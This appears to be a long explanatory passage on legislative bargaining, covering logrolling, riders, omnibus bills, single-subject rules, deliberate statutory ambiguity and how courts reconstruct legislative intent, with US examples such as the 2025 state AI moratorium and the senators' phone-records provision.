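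The same cycle can undo the deal. Fran can offer to vote for the harbour if Dee drops the hospital, which gives Dee 5 instead of 3 and halves Fran's loss. Eli would then join Fran to vote the harbour down, leaving Dee and Eli with neither project, as at the start. They can protect their bargain by putting both projects in one bill and barring amendments. An omnibus bill, which packages many separate measures for a single final vote, can protect such bargains on a large scale.

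### Why a logroll implies a cycle

Bernholz (1973), in *Logrolling, arrow paradox and cyclical majorities*, proved the connection between logrolling and cyclical majorities for two issues with two options each. Miller, in *Logrolling and The Arrow Paradox*, then gave a shorter proof for any number of issues. The shorter proof assumes an odd number of members who are never indifferent and whose preferences are separable, meaning that a member's view on one issue doesn't depend on how the others turn out.

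One combination follows the majority on every issue taken alone. In the example, it is no harbour and no hospital. Any other combination goes against the majority on at least one issue, so a majority would prefer the same combination with the decision on that issue reversed. Only the first combination could therefore be unbeaten. But a logroll is possible only if a majority prefers some other package to it, and then every combination loses to another. Because the number of combinations is finite, anyone who keeps moving to a combination that a majority prefers must eventually return to an earlier one.

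Miller found it somewhat ironic that students of American politics had typically stressed the importance of logrolling while dismissing Arrow's paradox as a mathematical curiosity. If trades are as common as they believed, cycles may be more common than the small number documented in Congress suggests. However, Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, note that rigorous data on vote trading are hard to collect.

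Separability also excludes some ordinary bills. Members might reject a bridge or a road alone but overwhelmingly support the two together, which would make the package a Condorcet winner. Other omnibus bills combine measures that would each have passed separately, so a judge cannot infer a cycle from a statute's length.

### Gains and losses from trading

Dee and Eli's trade leaves Fran worse off but raises the total from 0 to 2, assuming different members' gains can be added together. If each project cost the other two members 3 each, the package would give Dee and Eli 2 each and Fran −6. It would still pass 2–1, but the total would fall to −2. With a benefit of 5, Dee and Eli will trade whenever the cost to each of the other members is below 5, but the trade raises the total only if that cost is below 2.5.

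The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended logrolling in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. An ordinary majority vote gives Dee's strong wish for a harbour the same weight as Eli's mild objection to it. Vote trading lets a minority that cares intensely about one issue win on it in exchange for votes on issues that matter less to that minority. Buchanan and Tullock thought this made a "reasonably strong ethical case" for some vote trading.

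Their defence also suggests that a vote on a package can reveal how strongly legislators feel about its parts, which separate votes would hide. Dee's yes vote shows that she wanted the harbour more than she minded the hospital. But the package passes however much Fran minds, so it passes just as easily when the projects cost more than they are worth.

Trading can even hurt the people who do it. Casella and Macé describe an example by William Riker and Steven Brams with three members and six proposals. Without trading, every proposal passes 2–1 and each member gains 2. Each pair of members then trades votes to defeat two proposals, which raises each partner's total by 2 but lowers the third member's by 6. After all three pairs have traded, all six proposals fail. Each member has gained 4 from their own two trades and lost 6 from the other pair's trade, so everyone ends with 0 instead of 2.

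Tullock had also argued that trading would lead a legislature to the Condorcet winner if there was one. Under Miller's assumptions, the only possible Condorcet winner is the combination that members would have reached without trading, as R. E. Park had shown in 1967. If that combination is the Condorcet winner, trades that change the outcome lead away from it, though later trades may lead back. Casella and Macé conclude that trading votes for votes reliably improves on ordinary majority voting only under strong and usually special assumptions.

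A rider needs no trade. Dee and Eli each gain 3 from their package, so an agenda setter has room to add something they dislike. Suppose a committee chair attaches a favour to a shipping company, leaving each member worse off by 1. All three would vote against the favour alone, but the package still passes 2–1. Unlike the harbour and the hospital, which each gave one member a reason to vote yes, the favour gives no member a reason to do so. The legal scholar Gilbert argues in *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* that riding is distinct from logrolling and "more threatening".

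### The omnibus paradox

Legislators vote on whole bills, but lawsuits usually concern one part. Jorgensen and Shepsle (1994), in *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, call the resulting difficulty the "omnibus paradox". To learn whether a majority supported one title (a main division of a bill), a court would need a vote between the whole bill and the same bill without that title. A bill with 20 titles would require 20 such votes, and legislatures rarely hold them. The final vote shows at best that the necessary majorities and veto players accepted the package.

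Even a vote on removing one title can mislead. Suppose Fran moves to strike the hospital. Dee would prefer the harbour alone, but she knows that without the hospital Eli will help defeat the bill. She therefore votes to keep the hospital, and Fran's motion fails 1–2. The record then appears to show that two members support the hospital, although only Eli wants it.

Jorgensen and Shepsle suggest thinking of a title as a concession that one faction made to win another's support. They accept that the plain meaning of a title binds, because the enacting coalition approved the package knowing that someone would implement all of it. They are more worried about courts extending a title to cases that nobody anticipated, since a broader reading makes the concession larger. Dee loses 2 from the hospital and gains 5 from the harbour. If a court reads the hospital provision to include a nursing school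 and her loss rises to 4, she would still have accepted the deal. If her loss rises above 5, she would have refused, and the bill would have failed.

The same arithmetic counts against narrow readings. If a court reads the hospital provision so strictly that it is worth only 1 to Eli, he would have refused to accept a loss of 2 on the harbour in exchange for it. The argument gives courts no general reason to read titles narrowly. It favours staying close to the terms that both sides could see, but when the disputed words fairly allow two readings, the terms of the trade are unclear.

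### The ten-year bar on state AI laws

On 22 May 2025 the US House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act by 215 votes to 214 (IAPP, *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*). Most of the argument was about taxes, spending and immigration, but the bill also barred states from regulating artificial intelligence for ten years. According to The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025), members had eight hours overnight to read the final version of the 1,037-page bill.

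Less than two weeks later Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted yes, wrote that she had not known about the AI section and would have voted no if she had. MeriTalk reported that she told a hearing she had thought she was voting on "taxes, energy, and border security". Another Republican, Mike Flood of Nebraska, said much the same about a provision limiting judges' power to hold people in contempt.

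If Greene had voted no and nobody else had changed sides, the bill would have failed, but party leaders might have found another vote or dropped the AI section. Members also have a motive to plead ignorance. The New York Times notes that House Republicans often used a bill's size to excuse votes for unpopular provisions. Brendan Boyle, a Democrat, had raised the AI section during the debate, and a committee had approved the contempt provision three weeks before the House voted.

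The Senate considered the bill under a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster but restricts provisions mainly about other matters. Senator Ted Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband money. He then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a critic of the ban, to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* reports that the deal collapsed and that the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the provision.

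That result overstates the opposition to a pause on state laws. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that Cruz himself voted to remove the provision after weeks of trying to save it. The later votes are more informative about the bargain. The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51–50, with the vice-president breaking a tie, and the House accepted it 218–214. Since the coalition survived without the AI provision, the provision was probably a rider and not a concession needed to win a decisive vote.

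### The right to sue over phone records

In November 2025 Congress passed a funding bill to end the longest government shutdown in American history. One provision let senators, but not members of the House, sue the government for $500,000 each time it obtained their data without telling them. *House votes to repeal new law that allows senators to sue government* (Freking and Jalonick, 2025) reports that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, added the provision in the final hours before the Senate voted. He was responding to news that the FBI had examined senators' phone records while investigating attempts to overturn the 2020 presidential election.

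Members of the House found the provision before they voted. On 11 November the Rules Committee voted 8–4 against removing it, according to the Washington Examiner's *House panel greenlights Senate funding measure, paving way for floor vote*. Tom Cole, the Republican chair of the Appropriations Committee, said there that he supported the bill but not "every single provision" in it. Other Republicans threatened to derail the bill until Speaker Mike Johnson promised a later vote on repeal. The House passed the bill on 12 November, and the president signed it.

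On 19 November the House voted 426–0 for repeal, as the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of November 19, 2025* (2025) records. According to the Congressional Record's *Repeal of Senate Notification Requirements Relating to Legal Process* (2025), the sponsor, Austin Scott, said that members had been forced to choose between opening the government and keeping it closed. In the same debate, his fellow Republican Chip Roy said he had yet to meet one person in the House who supported the provision.

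Thune refused to bring the repeal to a vote, so House leaders made it a rider too. On 22 January 2026, the House voted 427–0 to attach it to spending bills that Congress had to pass by the end of the month to avoid another partial shutdown, according to Bloomberg Government's *House to Jam Senate by Repealing Power to Sue Over Probe* (2026). The House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026) records a vote of 341–88 on the package. The president signed it on 3 February, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 7148 Signed into Law* (2026).

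These votes allow a comparison that is usually unavailable for omnibus bills, between support for a package and support for a single provision in it. In November a majority enacted a provision that no House member voted to keep a week later. In January 88 members voted against a package containing a repeal that the House had just approved without dissent.

Members risked little by voting for repeal. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called the November vote "for show" because Thune had not agreed to take up the bill, and few members would have wanted to defend large payments to senators. But some Republicans' opposition is more credible because they had objected before the original bill passed, when doing so might have prolonged the shutdown.

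### Provisions members missed and provisions they accepted

If Greene's account is true, her vote is no evidence of what she wanted from the AI provision. Solan defends legislative intent by arguing that members adopt the intent of the few who handle the details. That argument fits Greene's case badly, because she relied on her colleagues to write the bill but rejected this provision when she learned of it. She intended to pass the text, but it is hard to say that she shared its drafters' aim.

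Cole and Scott knowingly accepted the phone-records provision, and their yes votes showed that they preferred a law containing it to a longer shutdown. They intended to put up with the provision, but they did not share the purpose of the senators who wanted it. Senator Mike Rounds, for instance, hoped to send the administration a message. If a court had needed to decide what counted as a separate violation, most House members would presumably have wanted the reading that produced the fewest violations.

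The argument against extending a provision beyond the terms members accepted is strongest when they accepted those terms knowingly. Scott understood that senators could claim $500,000 per account and per occurrence, and a court that extended the provision further would have gone beyond what he agreed to. Greene didn't know the AI provision was there, so she didn't agree to any particular terms for it. A court could apply the argument only to members who had read the provision in question.

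Some of the senators whose votes enacted the phone-records provision knew less about what it meant than the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, who helped settle its wording and then voted against the bill. NOTUS's *Republican Senators Want to Repeal the Phone Data Provision* reports that Markwayne Mullin learned of the provision only after the vote. John Kennedy, a member of the Appropriations Committee, said he had repeatedly asked about late additions without hearing of it.

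A judge cannot tell from a roll call which members overlooked a provision and which accepted it. Members' statements can help, but their timing matters. Cole expressed his reservations before the House voted, while Flood explained himself afterwards to a hostile town-hall audience.

### Single-subject rules

Forty-three US states constitutionally limit each bill to one subject, according to CSG Midwest's *Capital Closeup* (2024). The US Constitution has no such rule. People now usually defend these rules as a way to prevent logrolling and riders, but Marshfield (2026) examined 63 debates from state constitutional conventions and found that the framers were mainly responding to two nineteenth-century problems: the dysfunction that local and private laws caused in legislatures, and uncatalogued statutes.

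Single-subject rules are hard to apply because a subject can be defined as broadly or narrowly as one likes. A harbour and a hospital are two subjects, but both fall under "public works". A Nebraska law challenged in 2023 dealt with abortion and gender-affirming care, which one could describe as two subjects or as health care. Richard Briffault's *The Single-Subject Rule* finds that courts and commentators have not produced a clear and consistent definition. The political scientist David Schultz told CSG Midwest that the rule has been "de facto dead" in Minnesota for a quarter of a century.

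Evidence from ballot measures suggests that single-subject rules constrain judges to some extent. In *Does Law Matter?*, Gilbert used surveys to measure how many subjects each proposition contained. A judge was 78 percentage points more likely to find a violation in the proposition with the highest count than in the one with the lowest. Judges' ideology also predicted their votes, especially on politically prominent measures. These results may not carry over to legislatures, where members can bargain over a bill's contents before voting.

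Strict enforcement of single-subject rules would prevent useful trades along with harmful ones. Dee and Eli's projects pass 2–1 as a package whether they cost the other members 2 or 3 apiece, so a court cannot tell from the vote whether the trade raised the total. Richard Hasen and John Matsusaka's *What's Next for the Single Subject Rule?* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011) recommends that courts defer to legislatures, partly because no objective standard separates good logrolls from bad ones.

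Members could still trade votes across separate bills, but they would have to trust each other. Casella and Macé describe laboratory experiments by Fischbacher and Schudy in which people voted on issues one after another and could return favours. Groups approved the earlier issues more often than the later ones, so someone whose project came last could help the others and get nothing back. If Dee and Eli kept their promises, a judge reading the hospital statute would find no mention of the harbour. Gilbert argues that political transparency requires legislators to package their compromises together.

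A rule aimed at riders avoids some of these problems. Law360's *One-Subject Rule Strategy Can Defeat Dangerous State Laws* sets out a test from *Goff*, an Ohio case. The criteria are whether a provision is substantial but tucked into a very long bill, whether it is controversial enough to deserve its own debate, and whether it fits the rest of the bill so badly that its inclusion looks tactical. The House's ban on state AI laws would probably have failed that test. But drafters can adapt. After Senator Cruz tied the ban to broadband money, the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, found that it complied with the limits on budget bills.

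### Item vetoes and severability clauses

An item veto lets an executive strike out part of a bill and sign the rest. Many state governors have this power over spending bills. The president does not, because in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998) the Supreme Court struck down a statute that had granted a version of it.

Item vetoes work well against riders. If a governor strikes out the favour to the shipping company, all three members are better off by 1 and Dee and Eli's bargain survives. But the governor could strike out the hospital instead. The harbour, which would have failed 1–2 alone, would then become law, and Eli would have supported it and got nothing in return. If he foresees this, he will want the governor's promise before he trades, which makes the governor a party to the bargain.

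Courts face a similar choice when they find one provision unconstitutional and must decide whether the rest of the statute survives. A severability clause provides that it should. Jorgensen and Shepsle accept that such a clause may reveal what the enacting coalition wanted. If the statute has no clause, they ask whether a court should presume that its titles form a "seamless web" or that the legislature combined them for convenience. Treating the titles as inseparable protects Eli from paying for the harbour without getting his hospital. It also lets Fran, who lost the vote, defeat both projects by finding a constitutional flaw in one.

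A severability clause does not prove that a majority would have passed what remains. Eli might accept the clause as a gamble, since he gains 3 if the hospital survives and loses 2 if a court strikes it down. The package is worth his vote if he thinks the chance of losing the hospital is below 60%. A court that strikes down the hospital and leaves the harbour respects the terms Eli accepted, even though he and Fran would have voted against the harbour alone.

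## Deliberate ambiguity and delegated choices

Dee and Eli could trade because each cared more about their own project than about the other's. Two factions that want opposite things from the same provision have nothing of that kind to trade, though both may badly want the rest of the bill. Jorgensen and Shepsle take the case of a clean-air bill whose supporters disagree about places where the air is still pristine. One faction wants approach A, full protection everywhere. The other wants approach B, which would allow some pollution in those places. The drafters have five options:

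- write A alone
- write B alone
- write a compromise between A and B
- write both A and B, in separate titles that contradict each other
- write neither and stay silent

Jorgensen and Shepsle assume that each faction would rather have no bill than a bill with only the other side's approach, so neither approach can pass alone. If the factions can't agree on a compromise, they can still pass the bill by including both approaches or leaving both out.

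Jorgensen and Shepsle compare writing both factions' titles into a statute to entering a lottery. Neither faction knows which title a court will enforce when the two conflict, so each accepts some chance of winning completely and some chance of losing completely.

### When a lottery beats a compromise

Suppose the rule for pristine areas can fall anywhere from 0 (no new pollution) to 10 (no limit). The protectors want 0, the developers want 10, and the available compromise is 5. If the bill contains both titles, a court will choose 0 or 10 with equal probability.

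A faction's choice then depends on how much worse things get for it as policy moves away from its ideal:

| Loss equals | Loss from the compromise | Average loss from the lottery | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the distance | 2.2 | 1.6 | Lottery |
| Distance | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Distance squared | 25 | 50 | Compromise |

A faction in the top row likes risk, because losing half of what it wants hurts almost as much as losing everything. Protectors might feel that way about a canyon if they think one power station would spoil the view nearly as badly as five. A faction in the bottom row dislikes risk and would give up a lot to avoid the worst result.

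Optimism can produce the same choice without any taste for risk. Suppose each faction's loss equals the distance and each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning in court. Each then expects an average loss of 3 and turns down the compromise at 5. No other compromise would work either, because the protectors would accept nothing above 3 and the developers nothing below 7. The two estimates add up to 140%, so they can't both be right, but each side's lawyers may believe their own forecast. Factions that dislike risk as much as the one in the bottom row would need to be more than 75% confident of winning to turn down the compromise at 5.

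Jorgensen and Shepsle add that a coalition unhappy with a court's ruling can legislate on the subject again. This safeguard is limited in Congress because, if the court chooses 0, the protectors favor the status quo and need to control only one veto gate to preserve it.

A judge who declares that Congress "intended" A gives the protectors a victory they could not win in the legislature, and attributes that intent to colleagues who refused it. Jorgensen and Shepsle treat contradictory titles as evidence that the coalition had no coherent position on the point and gave the court "a free shot at policymaking". The two factions did share one intention, to pass the bill and let somebody else settle the quarrel. That is more than a bare intent to enact words, but the judge cannot use it to resolve the question about the canyon.

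### Telling design from accident

A statute can be unclear for reasons that have nothing to do with disagreement. The council's ban on vehicles in the park might fail to settle a case in any of these ways:

| Cause | What a court can look for |
|---|---|
| The clerk left out an exemption for bicycles that the council had approved | The wording the council approved |
| Nobody on the council had imagined electric scooters | What the council would have decided, or what its purpose requires |
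| The councillors disagreed about bicycles and chose "vehicles" because both sides could vote for it | No decision of the council on bicycles exists |
| The by-law bans "vehicles that the park keeper considers dangerous" | Whether the keeper stayed within that power |

The difficulty is that the first three by-laws could have exactly the same text. The Congressional Research Service notes that legislators also choose general words even when they agree, because they want to cover "categories of conduct" rather than list particular acts. Jorgensen and Shepsle concede that drafters may knowingly leave a contradiction in a bill because it isn't worth fixing, and that this may be the usual explanation.

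To show that an ambiguity was deliberate, one needs evidence that legislators saw the question and disagreed about it. An earlier draft that answered the question is good evidence. Conflicting speeches are weaker evidence, since factions that left the text unclear on purpose have a reason to put rival accounts of its meaning on the record.

### Shifting the blame

Legislators may also leave a choice to others when they agree about what they want. In a 1982 article, the political scientist Morris Fiorina asked why legislators hand regulation to agencies instead of writing precise rules for courts to enforce. Part of his answer was that voters then blame the agency for the costs. Jorgensen and Shepsle credit the article with an earlier version of the lottery idea.

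Suppose a member who votes for a strict pollution limit would gain 6 units of support from people who want clean air and lose 8 from workers in the affected factories. If an agency sets the limit instead, voters associate her less closely with the result. She might keep half the credit and only a quarter of the blame, which turns a net loss of 2 into a gain of 1. Even if credit and blame both fell by half, her loss would shrink from 2 to 1. When a decision would gain her more support than it lost, she would usually prefer to make it herself and be seen doing so.

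Fiorina's account creates a different problem for judges than the lottery does. The members who pass the bill may all want a strict limit but hide it. A court might discover what they wanted if it looked hard enough, but they deliberately avoided enacting it.

The political scientist Mark Graber argued in 1993 that legislators do the same with courts, particularly when an issue splits their own party. His examples were slavery in the western territories before the Civil War, the control of business monopolies, and abortion. Party leaders encouraged judges to decide these questions, or were glad to let them, because any clear position would have driven away part of their coalition. Graber used these cases to challenge the common picture of courts overruling a settled majority, since in his examples there was often no such majority.

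### The securities law of 1995

Few statutes allow a test of these ideas, because the question in dispute has to come before many judges in the same form. Grundfest and Pritchard (2002), in *Statutes with multiple personality disorders*, found one in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Shareholders who sue a company for fraud must show that its managers acted with a guilty state of mind, usually before they can demand internal documents. The act required their complaint to state facts that create "a strong inference" of that state of mind. Judges dismiss cases in which they find the facts too weak to meet this standard, and cases that survive almost always settle.

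Congress took the phrase from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, where plaintiffs could satisfy it by showing that managers had both a motive and an opportunity to commit fraud. That was already the strictest test in use. Republicans then added a statement to the conference report that the act did not codify the Second Circuit's case law, which suggested an even stricter standard (Perino 2006, *Law, Ideology, and Strategy in Judicial Decision Making*). President Clinton vetoed the bill, partly because of that statement, and said he could accept a standard no higher than the Second Circuit's. Congress overrode the veto. Republicans were well short of two-thirds of either chamber, so the override needed Democratic votes, and prominent supporters of the act disagreed about what it required.

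Grundfest and Pritchard reasoned that if the usual methods of interpretation work, judges given the same words and record should soon agree. If the judges stay divided, the legislature was better at obscuring the statute's meaning than the courts are at interpreting it. They used trial-court rulings because appeals courts issue too few for statistical analysis. Perino reports that they collected 167 rulings, and that judges appointed by Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter were more likely than others to read the act in the plaintiffs' favour. Nixon and Ford were Republicans and Carter was a Democrat, so the pattern was not a simple party split.

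Perino gathered 268 rulings from 1996 to 2004, all by trial judges whose own appeals court had not yet settled the question:

| Reading of "strong inference" | Rulings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the Second Circuit's test | 101 | 38% |
| Intermediate: motive and opportunity are sometimes enough | 64 | 24% |
| Strictest: motive and opportunity are never enough | 17 | 6% |
| No choice, because the result would be the same on any reading | 86 | 32% |

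The intermediate reading emerged last, and eight of the eleven appeals courts that analysed the question eventually adopted it. In effect, judges wrote the compromise that Congress had not written. Perino found that, with other factors held constant, trial judges were more likely to choose this reading when their politics differed from those of the appeals court above them. He inferred that they were choosing a reading the higher court would tolerate. If he is right, the odds in this lottery depended partly on how the trial judges' politics compared with those of the court above them.

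Pritchard and Sale (2005), in *What Counts as Fraud?*, call the provision "purposefully vague" and examine how the disagreement over it affected shareholders. They compare the Second Circuit with the Ninth, which covers California and had adopted the strictest reading. Through 2002, courts in the Second Circuit dismissed 36% of 66 cases, and courts in the Ninth dismissed 63% of 89. Plaintiffs in the Ninth Circuit may have brought weaker cases, but the 27-point gap makes it hard to regard the vagueness as harmless.

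In 1998, in return for Clinton's support for another securities law, Congress put a statement into that law's legislative history that it had meant the 1995 act to adopt the Second Circuit's standard. Perino notes that many courts gave this statement little weight because it came three years after the vote.

The Supreme Court answered the question in 2007 in *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd*. SCOTUSblog reported that the justices ruled, by eight votes to one, that an inference of guilt is strong if it is "cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference" of innocence. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, noted that Congress had not defined "strong inference" and sought a workable test that would curb frivolous suits while preserving good ones. Both factions could have accepted those goals in 1995. They had disagreed about how many good suits to risk losing in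 order to stop bad ones, and the Court had to decide that itself.

Cox, Thomas and Bai argue that the Court avoided the hardest issues in *Tellabs* and allowed the appeals courts' different readings to persist. The Court said that motive was relevant but not always necessary, so lower courts still had to decide how much a particular motive proves.

The story fits the lottery well, though it does not show that everyone involved knew they were entering one. The Republicans who wrote the conference report may have believed they had won outright.

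### The silence of the Civil Rights Act of 1991

The evidence that Congress chose ambiguity deliberately is stronger for the Civil Rights Act of 1991, because an earlier bill had settled the question that the act left open. The act allowed many victims of deliberate job discrimination to seek damages before a jury for the first time, but did not specify whether they could do so in cases that had begun before it passed. A bill that Congress approved in 1990 had expressly covered pending cases. President George H. W. Bush vetoed it, objecting to this among other things, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. The 1991 act stated only that it would take effect "upon enactment", with a few exceptions.

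Both sides had reason to hope the courts would agree with them. In one line of cases, the Supreme Court had told judges to apply the law in force when they decide a case, while in another it had told them to presume that new laws do not apply retroactively. Senator John Danforth, a Republican sponsor, said that the act would not apply to past conduct, but Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democratic sponsor, said that the courts would have to decide.

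Barbara Landgraf had sued her employer over sexual harassment by a co-worker, and her appeal was pending when Bush signed the act. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) the Supreme Court ruled, again by eight votes to one, that she could not claim the new damages. Justice Stevens thought it highly probable that Congress had left the question of pending cases to the courts because it could not settle it as clearly as it had in 1990. He therefore applied a presumption that a statute does not attach new consequences to past conduct unless Congress clearly says so, rather than pretending to find a hidden decision.

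Jorgensen and Shepsle doubt that a court should fill an intended gap with its own version of legislative intent, since "the gap itself is the intent of the enacting coalition". A court must still decide the case, and a presumption is an honest way to do so because it does not attribute the result to Congress.

But a known presumption changes legislators' options for the next bill. In 1991 neither faction could be sure how courts would read a statute's silence about past conduct. Since 1994 courts have usually read silence to mean that a new liability does not apply to past conduct, so a faction that wants it to apply can no longer accept silence as a neutral outcome. Grundfest and Pritchard argue more generally that if judges can predictably give a meaning to words that legislators meant to leave ambiguous, the ambiguity loses its value as a tool of compromise. Whether that loss is harmful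 depends on whether the factions would then have found a real compromise or passed nothing.

### What congressional drafters say

Two statutes are too few to show how common deliberate ambiguity is. For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) put the same 171 questions to 137 congressional staff who draft legislation, mostly lawyers, over five months in 2011 and 2012. The sample was roughly balanced between parties and chambers, and covered 26 committees and the two professional drafting offices.

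Almost all of them accepted several explanations for ambiguity in statutes:

| Reason for ambiguity | Staff who accepted it |
|---|---|
| The need for consensus | 99% |
| The complexity of the issue | 93% |
| Lack of time | 92% |
| A wish to leave the decision to an agency | 91% |

These figures count drafters, not provisions. Nearly every drafter had met ambiguity that helped to secure agreement, but an individual drafter may have met it once or every week. Few drafters would probably have foreseen trouble with some of the words that have reached the Supreme Court as ambiguous, such as "student" and "percentile".

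The answers gave less support to the theory that legislators delegate to shift blame. Only 28% of respondents said that drafters mean agencies to fill gaps on major policy questions, and 33% said so of questions of major political significance, compared with 99% for details of implementation. Several staff described an obligation to settle big questions in Congress, and Gluck and Bressman conclude that Congress tries to "punt" such decisions less often than some scholars assume. However, staff may be reluctant to admit avoiding responsibility, and a few acknowledged that there is sometimes no alternative when members can't agree. The interviews also excluded the elected members, who are the ones who would escape blame.

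### Loper Bright and the single best meaning

Most ambiguous federal statutes reach an agency before they reach a court. From 1984, the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administers, on the theory that Congress meant the agency to fill the gap. In *Reclaiming the Legal Fiction of Congressional Delegation*, Bressman reports that critics consider this theory false because Congress is unlikely to think about who should have the power to interpret. Her survey of congressional staff, conducted with Gluck, only partly supports the critics. It found that 82% of staff knew *Chevron* by name and 58% said it played a role when they drafted, but most said ambiguity often does not mean they want an agency to decide.

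In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Courts must now use their own judgement about what a statute means and may not defer to an agency merely because the words are ambiguous. The majority reasoned that every statute has a single best meaning, even if it is hard to find. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, judges may still give an agency's view "respect" in some circumstances.

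If two factions chose a phrase because it could be read in two ways, they did not choose either reading as the best. A judge can still call one reading best, meaning that a reasonable reader would prefer it or that it fits better with the rest of the statute. That is a coherent job for a court, and textualists would say it is the only proper one. But the judge cannot claim that the enacting coalition settled on this reading. The ruling also does not expressly address cases in which two readings seem equally good, which is the result that skilful drafters of ambiguity aim for. Some commentators think that the agency's reading should then prevail.

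*Loper Bright* also changed the risks of leaving a statute ambiguous. Under *Chevron*, an agency led by a presidential appointee usually decided what the ambiguous title meant, and a later administration could adopt the opposite reading. The developers in the clean-air example could lose and wait for the next election. Courts now decide the meaning, and a court's reading normally lasts until a higher court or Congress changes it. The prospect of a longer defeat may make cautious factions more willing to compromise in future, but bargains struck between 1984 and 2024 now carry risks that nobody accepted at the time.

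Agencies still have some discretion, because the best reading of a statute may be that Congress gave an agency a choice. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court listed three such situations: a statute may tell an agency to define a term, empower it to fill in the details of a scheme, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The Center for Progressive Reform (2026), an advocacy group, explains that courts then "police" the outer limits of the choice and ask whether the agency acted reasonably, much as they did under part of *Chevron*.

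Judges and scholars disagree about how plainly Congress must delegate the power to interpret a statute. *Chevron's Legacy* (2025) argues that a statute can do so implicitly, and predicts that judges will differ over which reading is best. Judge Amul Thapar of the Sixth Circuit took a stricter view in *Moctezuma-Reyes v. Garland* (2024), an immigration case about what counts as "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship". The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, relies on his opinion in *Can There Still Be “Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright”?* to argue that judges should defer only where Congress has expressly conferred discretion or limited judicial review. The foundation fears that implied delegation would bring *Chevron* back under another name.

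Some courts may have kept deferring to agencies anyway. In *Lopez v. Garland* (2024), a Ninth Circuit panel accepted an immigration board's view of which thefts are crimes of "moral turpitude". In Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End*, the legal scholar Michael Kagan complained that the panel had not worked out the best reading for itself. Other judges have held agencies closely to the powers they were given. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *March–April Circuit Court Round-Up* (2026) quotes Judge David McKeague, who wrote that the National Labor Relations Board could not avoid the limits on its authority by announcing general rules while deciding individual disputes.

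Courts demand more under the major questions doctrine, which presumes that Congress does not delegate matters of vast economic and political significance unless it does so explicitly. SCOTUSblog notes that *Loper Bright* left this doctrine untouched. Gluck and Bressman's interviews with drafters broadly support the presumption. Yet these are also the matters on which factions are most likely to need a way to pass a bill without agreeing. Under a strict version of the doctrine, the protectors and the developers could still leave the canyon decision to an agency, but they would have to agree on explicit wording, and whichever side distrusted the agency would have a reason to refuse.

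## Reconstructing the bargain from those whose votes were needed

Jorgensen and Shepsle's clean-air example comes from a real dispute. The Clean Air Act of 1970 began by promising to "protect and enhance" the nation's air, but none of its detailed sections stated that places with clean air had to stay that clean. In 1972 a federal judge ruled that the Act required this anyway. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Barry Weingast and the economist Roger Noll, who write together as "McNollgast", think he misread the bargain Congress struck because he relied on the wrong statements.

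McNollgast proposed a method for reconstructing legislative bargains in 1992 and developed it in *The Use of Positive Political Theory in Statutory Interpretation* (1994). The method treats a statute as an incomplete contract. People who sign a contract can't foresee every event, and negotiating over all the events they can foresee would cost too much, so they leave gaps. If a dispute falls into a gap, a court can ask what the parties would have agreed. McNollgast want courts to ask the same about a bill's enacting coalition. Legislators who trust courts to do this can spend less time on drafting and need not renegotiate whenever circumstances change.

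The comparison also gives them a reply to Shepsle's claim that Congress is a "they". A union's agreement with an employer has a meaning even if most union members would have preferred terms that nobody put to them. When companies disagree about a contract, courts look at what the chief negotiators said and ignore what a particular shareholder thought. Congress has negotiators too, including committee chairs and the floor managers who steer bills through debate. The reply works only if Congress holds these people to account for what they tell their colleagues.

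### Whose statements count

The method starts by identifying the pivotal players. These include anyone who controls a veto gate, such as a committee chair, as well as the moderates whose support a bill's sponsors had to win. The president is usually one of them, unless Congress overrides a veto. A chamber can overrule a committee chair, but the more effort that takes, the more influence the chair has. McNollgast exclude members who opposed the bill in key votes or tried to gut it, even if they voted for it in the end.

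The next step is to discard cheap talk, meaning statements that speakers can make without giving anything up or facing a penalty if they are false. Many floor speeches are cheap talk. Representative Ken Hechler once inserted remarks in the *Congressional Record* admitting that he was really in his office, "typing this out on my own hot little typewriter".

Other members rely on a committee report when they decide how to vote, so if its authors misdescribe the bill, colleagues can stop trusting them or remove them from their posts. A floor manager who answers a question from a member whose vote is in doubt faces the same risk. But colleagues have no reason to punish exaggeration in a speech the manager gives to please voters at home, so the speech is cheap talk. On this view, presidential signing statements are cheap talk too, because Congress cannot reject them.

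McNollgast also give weight to actions that take effort, but effort shows that people care about a subject, not that their statements about it are true. Schwartz, Spiller and Urbiztondo (1994), in *A Positive Theory of Legislative Intent*, build a model on effort alone. Reports and long debates use up scarce time, so a court can infer from them that Congress cares about the subject and may reverse a ruling it dislikes. In this model, the act of producing the legislative history matters more than its content. A judge who relies on a particular sentence needs some reason to think that its author would have suffered for lying.

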